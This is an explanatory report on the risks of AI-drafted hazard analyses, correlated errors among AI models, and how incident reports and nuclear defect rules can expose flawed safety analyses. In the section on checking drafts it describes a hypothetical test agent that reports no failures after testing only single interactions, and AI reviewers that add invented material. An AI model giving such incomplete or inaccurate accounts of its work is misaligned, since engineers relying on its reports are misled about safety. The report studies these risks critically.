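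A ≥ H × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − s × H) = 0.85 × 0.899 ÷ 0.914 ≈ 0.84.

If the AI found 74%, the engineer's review would raise the total to only 76%, nine points below what the engineer finds working alone. The correction strengthens Siddique's argument, because when review adds so little, the AI has to be almost as good as the engineer for the two together to match the engineer alone.

### Four ways to divide the work

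AI-first review is the usual arrangement, but Siddique compares it with three others:

| Way of working | Who does what | Siddique's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes a draft and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| AI as clerk | Engineers do the analysis; the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
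| Engineer first | An engineer completes an analysis, then asks the AI to look for gaps | 90% |

The comparison is uneven because independent analysis uses three engineers and AI-first review uses one. With three reviewers, AI-first review would find about 73% of the hazards. With one engineer, independent analysis would drop to 84%, slightly less than the engineer finds alone. That can't be right, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's cannot remove anything from it. The drop below the engineer's own score occurs because Siddique deducts 12 percentage points for hazards that everyone misses, but only from independent analysis. Without the deduction, one engineer and the AI working separately would find about 95%.

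The AI also contributes very little to the 88%. If it found nothing, the same formula would still give almost 88% for the three engineers alone. A company could therefore get nearly the same result by hiring two more engineers instead of using the AI.

Having the engineer work first looks better in principle, because the AI's list cannot influence a finished analysis. The AI then finds some of the 15% that the engineer missed, and the engineer accepts most of its suggestions. But the estimate assumes that the engineer still gets the full time for the analysis. If a shorter schedule lowered the engineer's share from 85% to 78%, the AI's additions would only make up the loss.

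Using the AI for clerical tasks subtracts about one point, because a task that looks clerical sometimes turns out to affect the analysis, but Siddique assumes that it also saves 30% of the time spent on clerical tasks.

These estimates are too rough to rank the three alternatives, but they do support having engineers do their own search before they see the AI's results. A finished table doesn't show whether they did, so Siddique wants safety assessors to ask which way of working produced each part of an analysis and which entries came from the AI.

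### What experiments have measured

No published controlled experiment seems to have compared engineers' hazard analyses with and without an AI draft, though Siddique calls for one. The closest substitute is a software study, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. They wrote 24 reviews without help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had prepared the reviews listing every fault themselves but told the developers that an AI had written them.

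GPT-4 found an average of 42% of the planted faults in its reviews. Developers who started from those reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without help. They should have reached about 71% if they had searched as well as the unaided developers and their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's. Siddique's values for framing, attention and doubt predict 47%, assuming no cut in the schedule.

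That is a good match for guessed numbers, but some faults may have been hard for both GPT-4 and the developers to find, which would have kept the total low even if nobody's search had narrowed. Still, narrowing seems to have played a part. Across all the reviews, developers working without help commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371.

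The AI reviews did not save time either, even when they were complete, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. If a manager shortened the schedule because the AI was fast, the reviewers would lose time they needed.

AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the 42% is out of date. The developers who received a complete review usually kept every planted fault, which suggests that a better draft leads to a better result. It also means that the result depended mostly on the draft. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason for caution, together with an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many of the AI's comments but the changes took longer on average to complete. Reviewers may like starting from the AI's work anyway. Developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar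 tried two versions of an AI review tool and generally preferred the one that showed them the AI's review at the start, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025).

Doctors and other specialists do not accept everything an AI tells them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so they abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. The rate was higher when the AI was wrong, since the 560 assessments include cases where it was right. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

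A review of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), also gives some reassurance. Many of the studies that found strong over-reliance used online workers with no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, over-reliance was much weaker or absent.

Over-reliance could be worse in hazard analysis than in these tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI, and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Adding a missing hazard can take far more effort than correcting a label, because someone may have to write a requirement, change the design and plan a test. The pathologists also had a specific number to disagree with, but when an analysis omits a hazard, the reviewer has no statement to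 dispute.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that supports the engineer-first approach. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the advice. Asking an AI to explain its answer helps when the answer is easier to check than to work out, but otherwise explanations can increase over-reliance. An engineer has to redo much of the analysis to check that a list of hazards is complete.

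### Can software check the draft?

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that relies partly on ordinary software to make the analysis complete. The AI proposes the hazards, the controllers and the actions each controller can take. For each action, the software then creates four blanks, one for each way the action can be unsafe: it isn't taken when needed, it is taken when it does harm, it is badly timed, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. The AI must fill in each blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot skip one unnoticed.

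Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and claims that the analysis is complete. If a check finds an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the check.

The researchers also ran the tool on a description of itself. It was supposed to rediscover the eight rules that govern its operation, such as keeping a log of every request to the AI. A pair of strong AI models recovered all eight, and a weaker pair recovered three. In a separate test with 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, 21 detailed instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

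These safeguards work best against careless drafting. If the AI leaves out a controller or one of its actions, the software creates no blanks to fill in for it. The checks also look more at how a statement is written than at whether it is true. Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond within three seconds would probably pass, because it names a responsible person, gives a measurable limit and agrees with official guidance.

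For an automatic car brake, a drug infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. No safety engineers scored the lists, so it is unclear how many of the extra entries were real hazards. When another model returned eight incomplete answers, the tool recorded the blanks as not applicable. The log shows this, but a reader who did not open it could mistake a technical failure for a judgement that no hazard existed.

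An AI can also act as the reviewer. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four AI models review safety cases and similar arguments. The reviews were often useful, but some were too general to act on or contained invented material. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine them. The Department of Energy plans an AI reviewer that will compare AI-written licence documents with the regulator's guidance. It could find a missing section, but it might miss a hazard of a particular new reactor, because general guidance cannot list them all.

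If an AI writes both the analysis and the tests, the tests could have the same gaps as the analysis. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, imagines an industrial control system in which one AI agent assigns another to test combinations of inputs. The second agent reports no failures but has tested only single interactions. An engineer who reads its summary would think the combinations were safe. Enoiu lists 12 forms of over-reliance like this one but has not yet measured how common they are.

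### When several AI models agree

A company could ask several AI models for the same analysis and trust what they agree on. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. If they all miss the same hazards, their agreement only makes the company more confident in an incomplete analysis.

Tests on questions with known answers show a good deal of overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth:

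effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so a method that chooses among their answers cannot be right on more than 94.8% of these problems. Chen also predicted the number of joint failures from how often pairs of models failed together, but the prediction was less than half the actual number. Comparing models two at a time can therefore make a large panel look safer than it is. The 5.2% figure is based on few cases, and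 a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

Majority voting among models can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Voting is an especially poor way to compile a list of hazards, because it would remove a rare hazard that only one model had listed. Keeping every suggestion and having an engineer sort them is safer, although it takes longer.

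Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels chosen this way gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on each of the ten benchmarks. The largest reduction came on a very hard test, where these panels also left more questions unanswered. That could be useful in safety work if those questions went to an engineer.

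Nobody in these studies asked the models to find hazards. But the models probably learned engineering from many of the same books and papers, so a hazard missing from that literature could be missing from every model's list of hazards.

### Should engineers use AI drafts at all?

The Department of Energy's policy is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". This is sensible for the task the department tested, where a reviewer could compare the AI's document with the original analysis. It is a weaker safeguard when the AI has to find the hazards, because the expert then has no complete list to compare with the draft. The department's announcement describes an evaluation by one expert and gives no estimate of how many errors such an expert would miss. The department also hopes to halve review times, which could leave engineers without the hours they need for an independent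 search.

Two NASA researchers think the evidence for using AI in safety arguments is missing. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested whether the idea was effective. Some tested an AI's knowledge of notation whose rules are available online. Others tested whether it could reproduce small published examples, which may have been in its training data, or only compared one AI with another. None showed that AI could help with a full safety argument for a real system. On human oversight, the researchers write: "Supervision is a different task; we don't know how well humans do it".

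Graydon and Lehman also suggest that if an AI has learned common weaknesses in safety arguments, engineers could more cheaply use a checklist of those weaknesses, such as the 33 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues compiled. Any fair test of AI help should therefore include a group of engineers who use a good checklist. The NASA survey is from early 2025 and covers safety arguments, not hazard analysis, but later work has not filled the gap it identified.

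Guerra and Khlaaf, in *Fission for Algorithms*, raise a different objection to AI-written nuclear licence documents. An operator writes these documents partly to understand the plant's risks, and may not gain that understanding by editing an AI's draft. Guerra and Khlaaf also expect that checking such a draft carefully would take longer than writing the document. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws on their work and urges the US government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting.

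Part of their case is out of date. They cite a quiz on which GPT-4o and a Claude model got fewer than half the answers right, but a newer Claude model got full marks for factual correctness in the Idaho test. Their argument about understanding, however, would apply even to a perfect draft. It is a good reason to make engineers do the analysis themselves, but a weaker reason for a complete ban, which would also stop them from asking an AI to look for gaps afterwards.

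One reason to use AI in that way is that people miss a lot. The two reviewers in the study by Greenwell and colleagues mostly found different faults, so another reader with different habits could well find more. AI can also search more widely than a small team has time to. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used AI to help examine dozens of groups of people whom a system might affect, hundreds of possible losses and thousands of hazards. It warns that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis with such a tool.

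A long list doesn't prove that the AI found hazards people would have missed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers used AI to suggest accident scenarios for their own STPA. They warn that AI can skew which scenarios people consider, and they treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

Bloomfield thinks engineers should for now have to justify using AI in safety work, but he expects that they may eventually have to justify not using it. Researchers could test whether that time has come by giving the same system to engineers working in each of Siddique's four ways, and to others with only a checklist, and counting the hazards each group finds. The best systems to use would be ones whose hidden hazards came to light only in service, so that the researchers would not have to imagine the hazards themselves. They would also need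 cases that were not in the AI's training data.

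## Can incident reports reveal a flawed analysis before an accident?

The first sign that a safety analysis is wrong is sometimes an incident, meaning an event that does little or no harm but could have done more, or in which a safeguard doesn't work as its designers assumed. If the analysts assumed that pilots would react within three seconds and a crew takes a minute, the assumption was wrong for that flight even if it lands safely. But the crew has probably never seen the analysis, and the analysts may never hear about the flight, so somebody has to compare what happened with what the analysts assumed.

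An incident report can reveal a flawed analysis only if someone notices the event, reports it and includes the detail that conflicts with the analysis. The report then has to reach someone who knows what the analysts assumed and can get the analysis changed. This process worked after a train driver in Wales made a report in 2017, but it failed a year later after a Lion Air crew survived an MCAS failure.

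### The missing speed limits in Wales

Trains on the Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. The driver sees both on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces them. In October 2017 seven temporary speed limits were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

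*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes what went wrong. Late on 19 October the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it encountered a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The restart wiped the temporary speed limits from its memory, and a second computer that was supposed to send them again failed to do so. The signallers checked their display, which wrongly showed the limits in place, and let the trains run.

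The next morning three drivers passed through the area without reporting a problem. A fourth went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, which gives people at a crossing only three-eighths of the intended warning time. This driver raised the missing limits while talking to the signaller, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018). A technician investigated and found that no train was receiving any temporary limits. Staff switched to spoken and written instructions, and no accident occurred.

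The driver's remark led investigators to a mistake in the design. The second computer did not meet the highest safety level, as the signalling required, so the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to compensate. The check could work only if the display got its information independently of the computer's upload to the radio block centre, but one piece of software handled both. When it failed, probably because of a corrupted database, it sent the centre no speed limits and left the old ones on the display, so the signallers' check could not reveal that the limits were missing.

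Ansaldo's hazard analysis covered a failure to send or display the limits, and it required the display always to match the data in the radio block centre. But nobody wrote a requirement for separate data paths. RAIB thinks the software developers in Spain, who worked from specifications prepared in France, probably didn't know that separate paths were needed. The display test also didn't cover this kind of software failure. Much of the safety case came from an unfinished project for a French high-speed line. That project later moved its temporary limits into memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo saw no need to change the Welsh system because the signallers were checking the display.

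The driver could spot the mistake because railway staff also receive the temporary limits in a weekly notice. It also helped that the fault persisted from one train to the next, because each new driver had a chance to report it. One of four drivers did so that morning. That is a tiny sample, but if each driver has a 1 in 4 chance of reporting the fault, the chance that eight in a row say nothing is about 10%.

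Investigators came close to learning much less. To get the trains running again, staff deleted the database and let the system overwrite its logs, because nobody had told them what to save. The supplier then had to build a laboratory replica and work out from the software how the system behaved.

The system had also been in full use for more than six years, and it had given other signs of trouble. Software failures in the radio block centre affected trains more than three times as often as the reliability target allowed. Most were not dangerous in themselves, but every restart depended on the signallers' check. RAIB found that Network Rail, which owns the line, had no formal process for learning from the failures it recorded under the industry's standard. The failure categories for this type of signalling were blank on the standard's form in 2008 because nobody had enough experience to fill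 them in, and they were still blank in 2016. Network Rail replied that it was tracking the Cambrian defects locally in more detail. The rail regulator closed the recommendation on learning from failures in March 2024, more than four years after the investigators made it, as Stewart (2024) informed them in *RAIB Report*.

### What the previous Lion Air crew reported

On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aeroplane from Bali to Jakarta with the stick shaker active throughout. They stopped MCAS with the cutout switches. According to KNKT, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude displays disagreed and that a warning light for the control-feel system had come on. The entry did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The mechanics worked on the faults in the log and released the aeroplane, and the next crew took off without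 knowing how the previous crew had kept control.

In a separate electronic report to the airline, the captain wrote that the automatic trim had run "to the wrong direction", but attributed this to the difference between the speed readings and to an older trim function. The captain could not name MCAS as the cause because Boeing had left it out of the crew manual.

A fuller log entry might have saved the next flight, because mechanics who knew about the stick shaker could have checked the angle-of-attack sensor more closely. But it would not have exposed Boeing's wrong assumption unless the information had also reached Boeing. A mechanic who finds a bad sensor replaces it and has no reason to ask why one bad sensor can push the nose down. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that investigators had found at least six malfunctions on the aeroplane's flights since 26 October, although the airline's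 president denied that the aeroplane had been having problems. After the crash, Lion Air told its pilots to give engineers a "full comprehensive description" of defects, according to Onmanorama's *Doomed Lion Air jet was not airworthy on penultimate flight* (2018).

Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company could find no record of having told the FAA, and the MAX programme's chief engineer said he learned of the test only in 2020. He added that he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene, but the test had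 cast doubt on whether they would intervene in time.

### An estimate of fifteen more crashes

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the failure. On 3 December 2018 it estimated the remaining risk for a future fleet of 4,800 aeroplanes over 30 years. The House Committee reports that, even with these instructions, the FAA expected more than 15 further fatal crashes, killing over 2,900 people, if nobody changed MCAS. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying, but the Ethiopian aeroplane crashed in March 2019.

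Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with public safety. The agency answered that it had used the estimate to confirm that its order to pilots was the right step, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). A rough calculation helps explain that answer. If 4,800 aeroplanes each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one in every 9,600 years of flying by a single aeroplane. The fleet had reached 387 by March 2019, and that many aeroplanes would accumulate about 226 such years between December and July, so the FAA's figures implied a chance of about 2% of another crash before the fix. That is far from the near certainty that "15 more crashes" suggests, though many people would still refuse to accept a 2% chance of losing a full airliner to a known fault.

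The FAA tested Boeing's analysis with an estimate whose weakest number repeated Boeing's confidence in pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow its instructions and react correctly within 10 seconds. If only half did, the risk would be 50 times as high, and the FAA should have expected about one crash before July. When the FAA made its estimate, two crews had faced the failure. One had crashed, and the other had taken more than three minutes to reach for the cutout switches. Neither had seen the new instructions, so the FAA had some reason to expect better, but little reason to expect 99 crews in 100 to react correctly.

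Two weeks later Boeing explained to the FAA how it had analysed MCAS. The House Committee describes a list of gaps, including a failure assessment that Boeing completed before it changed MCAS and never redid. Boeing concluded that none of them broke the rules. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the FAA's draft review in early 2019, which the agency never finalised, reached the same conclusion. These reviews compared the analysis with the regulations, although the crash had raised the question of whether its assumptions were true.

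In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed DeFazio and a colleague on the crash, which the FAA described as a "one-off". The committee's majority staff, harsh critics of the agency, write that its officials were still focused on the pilots' mistakes. When the staff later asked Bahrami whether the single sensor and the other discoveries had raised serious red flags, he said no, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. By that reasoning, a crash can be evidence only about the pilots. AECL had argued similarly when it told a hospital that the Therac-25 could not have injured a patient.

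Later reviews focused on the FAA's method. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* mentions decade-old guidance and a lack of measurable data on human behaviour. HSToday reports that the government's inspector general also asked the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and that the agency agreed. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) concluded that risk estimates should build on the fault trees from the original approval. This would require someone to compare the old analysis with the new event, but Boeing had never drawn a fault tree for MCAS.

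### What two battery failures can prove

Boeing's analysis of the 787's lithium-ion batteries was easier to contradict because it predicted a failure rate. The battery is not an automated system, but the same arithmetic applies to any such prediction.

Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked aeroplane in Boston, and on 16 January another failed in flight over Japan. By then the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in that time is

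m = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

If the events are independent, the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m) ≈ m² ÷ 2, or about 1 in 74,000.

AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reports that officials at the time spoke of 100,000 hours. That total gives 0.01 expected events and a chance of about 1 in 20,000, so the prediction fails with either figure.

The Boston fire alone was less conclusive. If the predicted rate was correct, the chance of at least one event in 52,000 hours was about 1 in 190. An airliner's safety analysis contains many predictions, and if a thousand correct ones each had these odds, about five would appear this wrong by chance. A single unexpected event is therefore a good reason to reopen an analysis but a weaker reason to ground a fleet. The FAA roughly followed this approach, announcing a review of the 787's critical systems four days after the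 Boston fire and grounding the American fleet after the second event.

The prediction was based on about 14,000 similar cells that the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had in industrial use, none of which had vented. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) explains that the company used this record to calculate a failure rate at 60% confidence. At the more usual 95%, the same record would have given a higher limit of about one event in 3 million hours. Even at that rate, the chance of two events in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 7,000, so the choice of confidence level can't be the main reason the prediction was wrong.

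More likely, the industrial cells were a poor guide to cells in an aeroplane. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell were used or the conditions they operated in. Boeing had also assumed that an overheating cell would not make neighbouring cells overheat, mainly because of one test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into a cell. That test used an early version of the battery, without the electrical grounding it would have in the aeroplane. When Japanese investigators later repeated the test with a ground wire, the overheating spread.

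Nobody established for certain why the cells had short-circuited. Boeing redesigned the battery anyway and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke outside, so that the aeroplane could withstand even a whole battery overheating. The two incidents had caused only minor injuries, to a firefighter in Boston and four passengers during the evacuation in Japan.

### What a clean record can prove

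Two events were enough to reject a prediction of one event in 10 million hours, although no realistic amount of service without an event could confirm a prediction of one in a billion.

If events occur at a rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* hours with no events, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ *T*, and nothing stronger:

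| Hours without an event | Highest rate that the record still allows |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 hours |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours |

A fleet of 500 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 2,000 years to fly the number of hours in the last row. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but the aeroplanes would be modified in that time.

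Underreporting makes a clean record even weaker evidence. If people report only one event in four, the limit on the true rate rises to 12 ÷ *T*. An engineer interpreting an absence of reports therefore needs to know how likely people were to report an event.

### Persuading people to report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System exists because a warning about a misunderstood instruction reached too few people. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew thought "cleared for approach" meant they could safely descend, while the controllers assumed that pilots would keep clear of high ground themselves. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same area and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system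 for warning everyone else.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers have been able to report incidents to NASA. Reporting to the FAA would be riskier for them, because the FAA can suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA's analysts read the reports and send out alerts about hazards, but they cannot order anyone to act on the alerts.

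This design reduces the fear of punishment, but it does less for people who don't realise they have seen anything worth reporting. The three Cambrian drivers who reported nothing may have been in this position, since RAIB suggests that staff trust the speed on the screen so much that it can override what they remember from the weekly notice. If so, a system's reliability makes staff less likely to file the reports that could show where it is wrong.

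Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs, but the system is better at revealing that one exists. In November 2018, for example, a 737 MAX captain used it to complain, rightly, that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". But NASA's analysts would not normally see a manufacturer's hazard assessment, so someone at Boeing or the FAA would have had to connect the complaint with the assumption that pilots did not need to know about MCAS.

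### Starting from the assumptions

Leveson has proposed a way to make that connection less dependent on chance. Companies often track general measures of safety, such as the number of minor injuries, and hope that a rise will warn them of something worse. In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas recommend starting instead from the assumptions behind the safety analysis. They define a leading indicator as a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening. For each important assumption, engineers record how and when they will check it, and what they will do if it is false.

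An entry for MCAS might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Pilots respond to unwanted stabiliser movement within three seconds and trim it out fully |
| Check | Simulator sessions with airline crews; flight data after any sensor fault |
| When | Before approval, after every change to MCAS, and throughout service |
| If false | Reopen the hazard rating and tell the FAA |

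The test pilot's 10-second response in 2012 would have met the condition in the last row six years before the first crash. Data from the flight to Jakarta would also have met it, but someone would have had to check the data that night, and even then the airline and the manufacturer probably could not have acted before the next morning.

After the Cambrian incident, maintenance staff began checking daily that trains were receiving the temporary speed limits. This check works as a leading indicator, though it isn't called one, because it directly tests whether the trains have the data shown on the signallers' display.

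But engineers can monitor only the assumptions they have recognised. At Ansaldo, nobody seems to have written down that the display and the upload had to be independent. A large analysis also contains too many assumptions for engineers to watch them all closely. Leveson would choose which to watch by how vulnerable they are and how much harm their failure would cause, not by how probable failure is estimated to be, since that estimate may be as wrong as the analysis. Engineers must still judge which assumptions are vulnerable, and Boeing's engineers would probably not have considered their assumption about the pilots' response especially vulnerable.

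### Errors that give no warning

Some flaws cause many harmless events before they hurt anyone, and others cause an accident almost every time. Suppose that each time a flaw shows itself, there is a chance *f* of an accident. Otherwise the result is an incident, and there is a chance *q* that someone reports it, compares it with the analysis and gets the flaw corrected. If these chances stay the same from one event to the next, the chance of correcting the flaw before the first accident is

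(1 − f) × q ÷ [(1 − f) × q + f].

| Chance that an event is an accident | Every incident leads to a correction | One in four does | One in 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 96% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Certain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a poor reporting system will probably reveal a usually harmless flaw before it causes an accident. But the flaw in MCAS led to a crash on two of the three flights known to have been affected, so even perfect follow-up would have had only about a one in three chance of preventing the first crash. The calculation is too optimistic when the same belief leads people to dismiss every report, because the tenth report is then no more likely to be acted on than the first.

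The bottom row includes systems that get only one attempt. Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, and Mars Polar Lander had a single landing. Any warning for such a system has to come from a test. The lander's first leg test gave its engineers such a warning, but they did not connect it with the software.

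## Do existing reporting rules cover errors in analyses?

Most reporting laws require a report only after harm, such as a crash or an injury, so they don't cover a mistake that an engineer finds in an old hazard analysis before anything has happened. A few require a company to report a defect once it knows of one, even if the defect has never hurt anybody. Only laws of this second kind can make a company disclose an error in an analysis before the first accident.

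### Defects in nuclear plants

Since 1977, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a reporting rule that covers errors in analyses. The rule, Part 21, is published as *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It applies to "basic components" of nuclear plants, a term that includes safety-related design and analysis as well as hardware. If a supplier delivers a wrong calculation that could create a "substantial safety hazard", the calculation can count as a defect, just as a cracked valve can.

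The eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* sets the deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days after discovery, or send the NRC an interim report by then |
| Tell a director or responsible officer | 5 working days after the evaluation |
| Notify the NRC, preferably by fax | 2 days after the director learns of it |
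| Send a written report | 30 days after the director learns of it |

A company that took all the time allowed would first notify the NRC about ten weeks after the discovery. A supplier that decides it cannot do the evaluation must tell its customers within five working days. This requirement is useful for analyses, because the firm that wrote an analysis may not know how the plant relies on it.

The written report must describe the defect, the hazard and the correction. For a defective component, it must also give the number and location of all others of the same kind in use or on order. It does not have to explain how the mistake arose or identify who checked the work.

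In March 2005, GE Nuclear Energy reported a problem with the safety analysis of boiling water reactors under Part 21. A safety limit forbids running these reactors above about a quarter of full power when the reactor pressure is below 785 pounds per square inch. The limit exists because engineers had not shown that their formula for predicting overheated fuel worked at lower pressures. GE had found that if a pressure regulator failed and the steam valves opened wide, the pressure could briefly drop below 785 while the power was still high. GE did not expect this to damage the fuel, but a plant could violate a limit that its operators believed it would stay within.

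The report led operators of many plants to apply, plant by plant, to lower the limit in their licences, since later versions of the formula were valid down to about 685 pounds. The NRC was still approving these changes nearly ten years later. No one had to be hurt to prompt this work, and it helped that GE knew which plants had its reactors.

Plant operators have a separate duty to report certain events and conditions. The Federal Register's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) extends this duty to any single cause that could have stopped two or more channels in different safety systems from working, and lists the discovery of an inadequate analysis as an example. This comes close to a legal definition of a common-cause error. But the rule exempts shared dependencies that are an expected consequence of the approved design,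 so an operator could argue that a dependency was exempt because reviewers had approved it.

### When a calculation is wrong by 50 degrees

A second nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.46, applies to errors in one analysis, the calculation of how well a reactor's emergency cooling system would work. If a large pipe bursts and the reactor loses its cooling water, this system has to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F. Nobody can test this on a working reactor, so engineers calculate it. The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* defines the "evaluation model" for this calculation to include the computer programs, the assumptions in them, the input values and any part of the analysis done outside the programs.

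Companies must report every error that affects the calculated temperature at least once a year. If the error is significant, they have 30 days and must propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. An error is significant if it changes the peak temperature by more than 50°F, or if several errors and changes add up to more than 50°F when their signs are ignored. Three invented cases show the effect:

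| Original result | Errors found | Sum, ignoring signs | Corrected result | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000°F | +30°F | 30°F | 2,030°F | Report at least yearly |
| 2,000°F | +30°F and −30°F | 60°F | 2,000°F | Report within 30 days |
| 2,190°F | +15°F | 15°F | 2,205°F | Report as an event and propose immediate steps |

In the middle case, the two mistakes cancel, so the final temperature doesn't change. The company must still report them quickly, which is sensible because a model with two such mistakes may well contain others. An ordinary safety check would find nothing wrong, because it would compare only the final temperature with the limit.

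This rule applies whether a person or an AI made the error, so the company would have to report a wrong input that an AI tool supplied to the cooling calculation. But the rule works because the calculation produces a temperature, and engineers can rerun it and measure how much the error changed the result. There is no agreed way to measure the size of an error such as leaving a hazard off a list.

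### The 2026 rewriting of the nuclear rules

Both sets of deadlines were in force in July 2026, but the NRC is rewriting many of its rules under Executive Order 14300. A September letter to its chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), cites 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter questions whether the NRC has properly evaluated their combined effect on safety.

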